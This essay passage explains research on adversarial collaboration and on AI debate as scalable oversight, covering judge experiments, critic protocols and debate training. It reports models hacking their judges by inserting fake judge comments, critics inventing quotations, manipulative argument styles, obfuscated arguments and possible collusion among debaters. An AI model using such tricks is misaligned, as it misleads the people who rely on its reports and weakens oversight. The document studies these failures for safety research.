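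These answers can't all be taken at face value unless the studies ended in something close to a draw. The losers may have ignored the survey, or researchers may have judged the results in their own favor, as the bargainers did in the motorcycle case. An arbiter of several collaborations was more charitable, saying that nobody had changed their mind entirely but that the results hadn't required it, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

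The case that these collaborations produce better evidence is stronger, though it also rests largely on what participants say. Most rated their joint study above their other work and none rated it below, but people who have put unusual effort into a project want it to be good. The arbiters' testimony is more useful, since they had no theory to defend. They watched each team propose design choices that, without an opponent, would have led to confident and contradictory papers. Someone who saw just the first or just the second Linda experiment would have missed part of the result. Outsiders can also reanalyse the data when the collaborators release it, as the Cogitate team did in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026).

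A joint paper can also mislead onlookers, because two rivals who must both sign it have a reason to call the result a draw even when it isn't one. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested 6,181 Americans to see whether conservatives, extremists of both kinds or neither are slower to revise their beliefs in line with evidence. Their subtitle is "the answer depends on the question". That may well be true, but a reader should check the recorded predictions before accepting that everybody was partly right.

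### Who agrees to take part

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and none of those who had started a collaboration but not finished it replied. Participants most often advised choosing an adversary carefully, and they recommended people who are curious, respectful and humble. Following this advice makes a project more likely to finish, but it also makes the method less likely to include the stubborn researchers whose motivated reasoning does the most harm. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who doubt their own theory would pass a test are especially likely to decline. They suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory, who have less to lose, when its leaders refuse. The leaders can then say that the wrong person agreed to the test.

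Mellers and colleagues hoped that scholars would come to feel obliged to accept invitations to test their theories with rivals. Journals could encourage this by making the invitations public, so that readers could treat a refusal as evidence against the researcher's theory. The evidence would be weak at first, since a busy researcher with a sound theory may also refuse. A refusal would be harder to excuse if the journal offered to pay for the study and let the researcher help choose the arbiter.

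## AI systems debating before a judge

Researchers who study debate between AI models can assign a model to either side of a question, rerun the debate hundreds of times, and compare the judge's decisions with answers they already know. This gives them a direct measure of accuracy, which people who study real trials rarely have. The practical aim is to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

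### The 2018 proposal

Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who can't check an answer may prefer the one that sounds better, and the model then learns to sound right. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers. A person or a weaker AI model would judge the debate, and the judge's decisions would guide the training.

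The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. An example adapted from *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows why this might be true. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule it drew up meets all 200 requirements for speakers and rooms, but the schedule breaks one of them. An organiser who checks 20 requirements at random has a 10% chance of finding the conflict. If an opposing AI system has found it, that system can refute the claim by naming it, and the organiser then needs to compare only two entries.

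For debate to expose a flawed argument, the opponent has to find the flaw and the judge has to recognise it when the opponent points it out. Some flaws are harder to point out, because a dishonest system can spread an error through an argument too long for anyone to check (the obfuscated-arguments problem). Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that Irving and colleagues themselves questioned whether people would understand the debates.

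An AI system assigned to a side need not be "motivated" in the human sense. It can argue for an answer because its instructions tell it to, without wanting the answer to be true or believing it, so the evidence that lawyers and debaters persuade themselves doesn't apply directly. But the judge still hears a one-sided selection of evidence from each party and has to work out what is missing. A human judge also still has prior beliefs and confirmation bias. However, researchers can use the same model on both sides, so that neither can outspend the other as a large insurer can outspend an injured cyclist.

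### Consultancy and the experiments of 2022 to 2024

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent adds. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. In the early experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. When Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the text to the debaters but hid it from the judge, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan's group also found that making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes in Michael's consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Zachary Kenton and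 colleagues (2024) also tried tasks with no hidden text, and on these debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

Hiding the text favours debate because a quotation from it is verifiable evidence. A consultant who defends the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, but an opponent will quote that passage. The economic models discussed earlier also favour competition here. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. This suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. An AI system that knows more than its supervisor often can't prove its point with a quotation, so these early successes may not be good evidence of how well debate works in the cases that matter most.

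### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who begin with a mistaken belief. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

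Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, such as whether or not humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and then between two specific statements. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the false statement.

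The researchers aimed for groups in which about half the people began with the correct general belief. If most participants had begun with that belief, a procedure that changed nobody's mind would have looked accurate. In a balanced group, such a procedure would score only about 50%. A balanced group also let the researchers count how many people a procedure corrected and how many it misled.

Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose between the specific statements again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Two further groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others, so they provide additional tests of debate. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

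| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Right at first, then misled | Wrong at first, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate, before talking to AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

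Carro and colleagues' main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The other two debate groups improved less, and neither gain was significant by itself. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about 11 points is a more cautious estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the first row.

Consultancy corrected 41% of the people who had been wrong, compared with 35% for debate. But it also misled 44% of those who had been right, compared with 16% for debate. Consultants argued for true and false statements in separate sessions, so nobody rebutted the false ones, whereas in a debate someone always defended the right answer. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, without making them more accurate.

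An accuracy of 59% is still poor when random guessing would give 50%. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who had never heard of Concorde had no way to check either of these confident assertions.

Participants' confidence gave some indication of which decisions to trust. When those who had read a debate rated their confidence at 85 or more, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of their decisions were that confident. A supervisor could perhaps act on these confident decisions and have the others checked another way.

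Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Panels of judges

A group of judges might be more reliable than a single judge. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three participants who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote as its decision. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 46% and 65%.

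A majority vote among several judges can be slightly more accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. So a panel helps only if the debate leaves the average judge right more than half the time.

The people in these groups never met. When 127 participants did discuss the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Discussion helped far more with the four-card puzzle described earlier, because one person could prove the answer to the others. With the debate, a participant who was right could only repeat what a debater had already asserted.

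Reading the debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Three other large models showed no significant change. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so most had little to gain.

The researchers also tried to give AI judges a prior belief by instructing them to hold the correct or the mistaken view of a topic. After debate, accuracy rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had told each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore show how models handle conflicting instructions rather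 than how debate changes their beliefs.

AI judges often became less accurate when they worked together. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies that disagreed with the majority tended to give in, whether or not they were right. Panels of seven were no better than panels of three. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that combined different models, each with a different persona. A likely reason is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also found that discussion made small AI judges less accurate, although those judges heard no advocates and already had a reference answer.

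### Persuasive style in detective stories

How a debater argues can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story. The debaters could interpret its facts in their own way but not invent any.

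The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four manipulative styles: logical fallacies, impressive jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive. They applied each style both to the side that accused the culprit and, in separate debates, to its opponent. Each story had two versions of each combination of style and side, plus one ordinary debate, for a total of 68 debates.

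369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit. On average, the manipulative styles moved their judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose the side that used one of these styles. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each style to rule out chance.

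Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge every debate beforehand, and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. The result therefore shows the effect of jargon or long-windedness that has already been tested on other judges, rather than the effect of typical examples. Such manipulation is still a realistic threat, since a developer or an AI system could easily test arguments in the same way.

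The design also kept the opponent from answering the rewritten arguments. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's exactly as they were in the ordinary debate. The opponent's replies therefore answered an earlier version and never mentioned any fallacies in the new one. The supposed advantage of debate is that an opponent can expose such tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 8.6 points would remain if the opponent could reply to the rewritten speeches.

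The experiment also did not test what happens when both sides use the same style. The effects might cancel out, as equal exaggerations did in the example of the cyclist's damages. But they may not cancel completely, because a debater defending a falsehood has more use for tricks than one defending the truth, who can often rely on good evidence.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two. The mysteries in which it spoke first may have been easier.

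The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about manipulation might therefore protect them. But participants answered the question about manipulation only after giving their verdict. People may be quicker to see tricks in an argument they have already rejected, much as readers of the death-penalty studies found more faults in research that contradicted their views.

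### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used a different form of debate, in which no debater has to defend a position it thinks is false. One AI model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, chooses whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only from the proposer.

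The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it had all the evidence. The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, which measures how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, here on a scale of 0 to 100. A judge can't do well on this measure by accepting every solution. If 70 of 100 solutions were correct, a judge that accepted them all would be 70% accurate but would score only 41.

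The last two columns of the table show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, based on a review of their written reasoning.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
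| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings. In these, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. The judge also checked the critic's objections. If the critic said that a program failed on an input of zero, for example, the judge traced what the program did with zero. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. Having a critic seems to have made these judges less thorough.

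The two conditions always occurred together, so we can't tell whether one would be enough. Five pairings is also a small sample, and the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The finding is still practical, because both conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a debate.

The benefit came mostly from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. An organisation that wants only a verdict could therefore save money by stopping after one round.

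In the successful pairings, judges that heard the critic were almost exactly as accurate as the critic alone, so the organisation could have just asked the critic. The reason to have a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but the critics in this experiment chose their own side and had no reason to mislead anyone. The results therefore show that a judge can make use of a good critic, but not whether it would catch a deceptive one.

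### Advisers who can change their minds

Jiang and colleagues replaced the contest with a protocol that borrows from mediation between people. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the "crux", the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides. In the debate version, the advisers must defend their original answers to the end.

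The researchers used 620 expert-level questions that two strong models had answered differently, one of them correctly. The judges were two weaker models. The table shows average accuracy.

| Help given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| *No judge, always follow the stronger adviser* | *64.6%* |

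The judges did far better with debate than alone, but only about as well as if they had chosen at random between the advisers' two answers, which would have been right 50% of the time. So they learned what the two candidate answers were, but almost nothing about which was right. Reading separate opinions from the two models helped the judges more than reading a debate between them.

The cooperative version did best of the three, but the judge contributed very little. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases. The researchers counted how often one judge accepted the agreed answer, and it did so almost every time. More than a third of those agreed answers were wrong. Such mistakes are harder to notice than an open disagreement, because a judge who sees two experts agree has no obvious reason to be suspicious. Following the stronger adviser would have been slightly more accurate, though a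 weak judge may not know which adviser that is.

A simplified version of the formula in Jiang and colleagues' paper explains when cooperation should beat debate:

judge's accuracy ≈ share of cases where advisers agree on the truth + (share where they still disagree × judge's chance of choosing correctly)

Suppose the advisers agree on the truth in 61% of cases, agree on a wrong answer in 37%, and still disagree in 2%. A judge who accepts their answer when they agree and guesses when they disagree would be right 62% of the time. A judge who picks the right side in 80% of disagreements would be right only about 63% of the time, because the advisers rarely disagree. In a debate the advisers always disagree, so the first judge would be right 50% of the time and the second 80%.

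The experiment showed a smaller reversal of this kind. With one pair of advisers, cooperation was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about 3 points worse for stronger ones. Cooperation's advantage also varied between pairs of advisers, from 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 21.3 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

The cooperative protocol assumes that the advisers follow their instructions and try to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be about as dangerous in a debate, but that seems doubtful. If a dishonest adviser persuades an honest one to give way, the judge sees only agreement. In a debate the honest adviser has to keep objecting, so the judge at least knows there is a dispute. Cooperation may well be better than debate when the main worry is that AI systems make mistakes, but worse when the worry is that they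 deceive.

### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree partly because researchers compare debate with different baselines. Suppose a judge always believes an AI adviser that would choose the right answer 90% of the time if left to itself. The judge will be right 50% of the time if researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer in half the cases, and 90% of the time if the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. If the judge were right 70% of the time after a debate, debate would look better than the adviser in the first comparison and worse in the second.

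Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Carro and colleagues assigned false answers, which tests whether an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be misleading. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser choose the answer, which tests whether an opponent helps when the adviser is honest but fallible. A gain is therefore harder to achieve in the second experiment.

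Assigning sides can also make debate look more reliable than it is. Developers train their models to be truthful, and models sometimes refuse to defend a false answer or defend it badly. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to a consistent line so that the two would not drift towards the same position. A system trying to deceive the judge might argue for a falsehood much better than one that defends it only because it was told to.

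The judge's ability also matters, though probably not in a simple way. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. A judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one can't follow the arguments. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly. Their results also don't fit it perfectly, because the human judges benefited even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters. General ability may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the experiment with critics, Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate and could solve only 12.5% of its puzzles alone, while gpt-oss-20B did not benefit and could solve 59% of its programming problems.

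Differences in what the judge can check may explain more of the variation in results. A judge can trace a program on the input that a critic names, and can rely on a quotation that software has compared with the original text. The people who read about Concorde had to trust a debater's claims. The four experiments also used different questions, models and measures of success, so these explanations remain partly guesswork. Researchers could test them by using the same questions and judges across several groups, and varying only whether the judge can check the debaters' claims and whether the debaters choose their own sides.

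## AI systems trained to win debates

In most of those experiments, the debaters were ordinary AI models with no practice at persuading their judge. The 2018 proposal was more ambitious and used many rounds of debate to train the models themselves. A model trained to win debates will learn to say whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, and a scorer gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make more attempts like those that scored well. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. When a judge sets the reward, reward hacking becomes judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

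Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A model that solves 60% of its problems wins 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), and it would win more often if it solved more. But suppose a certain confident phrase makes the judge accept 90% of solutions, right or wrong. A model that uses the phrase wins 90% of the time however many problems it solves, so its accuracy can fall without reducing its reward.

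A model trained to win debates may face the same judge throughout training, so it can be rewarded again and again for exploiting even a small flaw in that judge. A trial lawyer also learns what works on juries, but she faces a new jury each time.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after they trained the debaters, but found no such gain from training a consultant. They assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training by debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

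Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the scoring). A generator wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic attacked it, and a weaker judge decided whether the generator's final answer was correct. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both the generator and the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train and which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

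The judge voted eight times on each solution. If r is the share of votes that went to the generator, then

generator's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If the generator won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers compared this with training the generator with the same judge but no critic. They also trained a generator using the true answers, to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect scorer. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems not used in training.

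| Who trained | Who set the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | Weaker judge | 72.6% |
| Generator and critic | Weaker judge | 74.7% |
| Generator alone | True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge and training with the true answers, a gain of two percentage points. That gain is small, and the critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, the generator had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

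This stability is valuable because developers would use an AI judge mainly on tasks where they don't have the true answers. Without those answers, they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The comparison was not quite even, because Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of the training examples taught the generator to write solutions. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking, although it would not easily explain the higher peak. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic, which suggests that the critic has to adapt as the generator learns new ways to exploit the judge.

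### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic's reward depends on persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, even when it is right. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins against correct and incorrect solutions alike, the generator gets no reward for either, so its reward no longer favours better solutions.

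The researchers restored the balance by penalising critics that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limits, the critic's conduct was not reassuring. Its instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, and it learned to quibble about matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the generator reply to the critic helped this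 weaker judge but made no difference in training with the stronger one. Elasky and colleagues had also found rebuttals of little use with untrained debaters.

Another experiment suggests why critics gain so little from honesty. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. So a critic can identify a wrong solution and still have trouble convincing the judge.

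In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (the paper has the same title), Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic need not matter. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This is a good argument if the aim is to train an accurate generator, but someone reading the debate to decide whom to believe would still have to deal with a critic that lies.

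### Why a similar study found more judge hacking

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

These two results are compatible. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but the generator still wins four times as often when it is right, so training still favours correct solutions. The generator stops learning from its reward only when the two rates are equal.

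Kenton and colleagues think the main difference between the studies is how hard the tasks were. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton's team believes this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). A critic that rarely sees a wrong solution has few real errors to find, so it may have to attack correct solutions to get its reward. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models. Their word limits may also have mattered, since their critic dominated when its output was unrestricted. The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

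Both used problems with a definite answer. In a dispute over whether an essay is well written or a research plan is sensible, the judge would have less to check, and a confident but empty objection might be more persuasive.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge is unbiased. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

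Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. The honest opponent has run the quick test and knows that one of the ten assertions is false, but not which one. When the opponent challenges a range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same assertion about each. After six rounds of guessing, the opponent has only a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the range with the factor every time. A number of this size would need about 300 rounds, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement.

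Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, do not think this particular example would defeat a debate, because the opponent could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so failing to find one proves nothing. But when they ran debates between people about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument that looked much like an honest one. The debater picks a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is false, argues that it supports the conclusion, and repeats this many times. The debater eventually has several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

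The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent says he suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. If an honest argument depends on 100 steps, and the judge is 99% sure of each and treats the doubts as independent, he should be only about 37% sure that all the steps are right. In the partial honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual points to favour the honest side.

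An opponent's failure to find a flaw is normally some evidence that there isn't one. Here it is very weak evidence, just as a red team's failure would be if its search had almost no chance of success.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent reads it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The dishonest debater in the prime-number example could no longer assert that a range contains no factors. It would have to show the check for every number in the range, which would take far too long. The quick test that shows the number isn't prime is short enough to write out.

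In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a mathematical version of this idea. Under their assumptions, the number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument, and the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited power. "Doubly efficient" refers to these savings for both the judge and the honest debater.

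The proof also covers human judgments that vary from person to person. In the researchers' example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

With uncertain judgments, small errors could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes a limit on how much they can affect the conclusion:

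change in the probability of the conclusion < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgment

The number of human ratings needed grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the formula in the published protocol requires millions of ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could probably work with far fewer, but the proof shows only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument if K stays the same.

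The more basic limitation is that someone must be able to write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be quite short while the version people could check is far too long to produce. Splitting the argument into parts and examining only some of them is the natural response, but it brings back the obfuscated-arguments problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

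*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but gives the opponent an easier job. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities show that the prover was right about the direction of the error, and loses if it was wrong. Human judgment settles the last claim.

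In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten assertions is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and that human judgment settles that assertion at once. Nine times in ten the assertion is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

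0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can gain an advantage only if it has some information about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can, on average, hardly distinguish from the truth. A dishonest prover can therefore gain very little from obfuscation.

An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this requires two further assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be "stable":

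chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one supporting claim is wrong

Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning it would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. In a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, so the same small doubts could undermine the conclusion completely. An honest prover who has only an unstable argument will lose, because the estimator can assign slightly low probabilities to many claims. The researchers accept this for the sake of safety, since the judge can't tell which unstable arguments are true. They suggest that software could check mathematical proofs instead.

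An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected. The theorem's practical value is also limited, because the estimator's effort is "comparable" to the prover's only if each claim has very few parts. With ten parts, the formula for the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. Training might find a good estimator with much less effort, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The theorem's guarantee also concerns average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

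*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a similarly efficient method could work with a single prover and no opponent. Debate requires both debaters to really try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that AI systems that already have harmful aims could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting with systems that don't yet do so.

Both proofs also treat human judgment as the standard of truth at the last step. The proof for doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among people, but neither proof allows for the same mistake by nearly everyone. If most raters find a confident false statement more convincing than a hesitant true one, the debaters can learn to end every dispute on such a statement. The judge's bias toward long criticisms in Kenton's experiments was an error of this kind, and the researchers had to notice it themselves before they could set a word limit.
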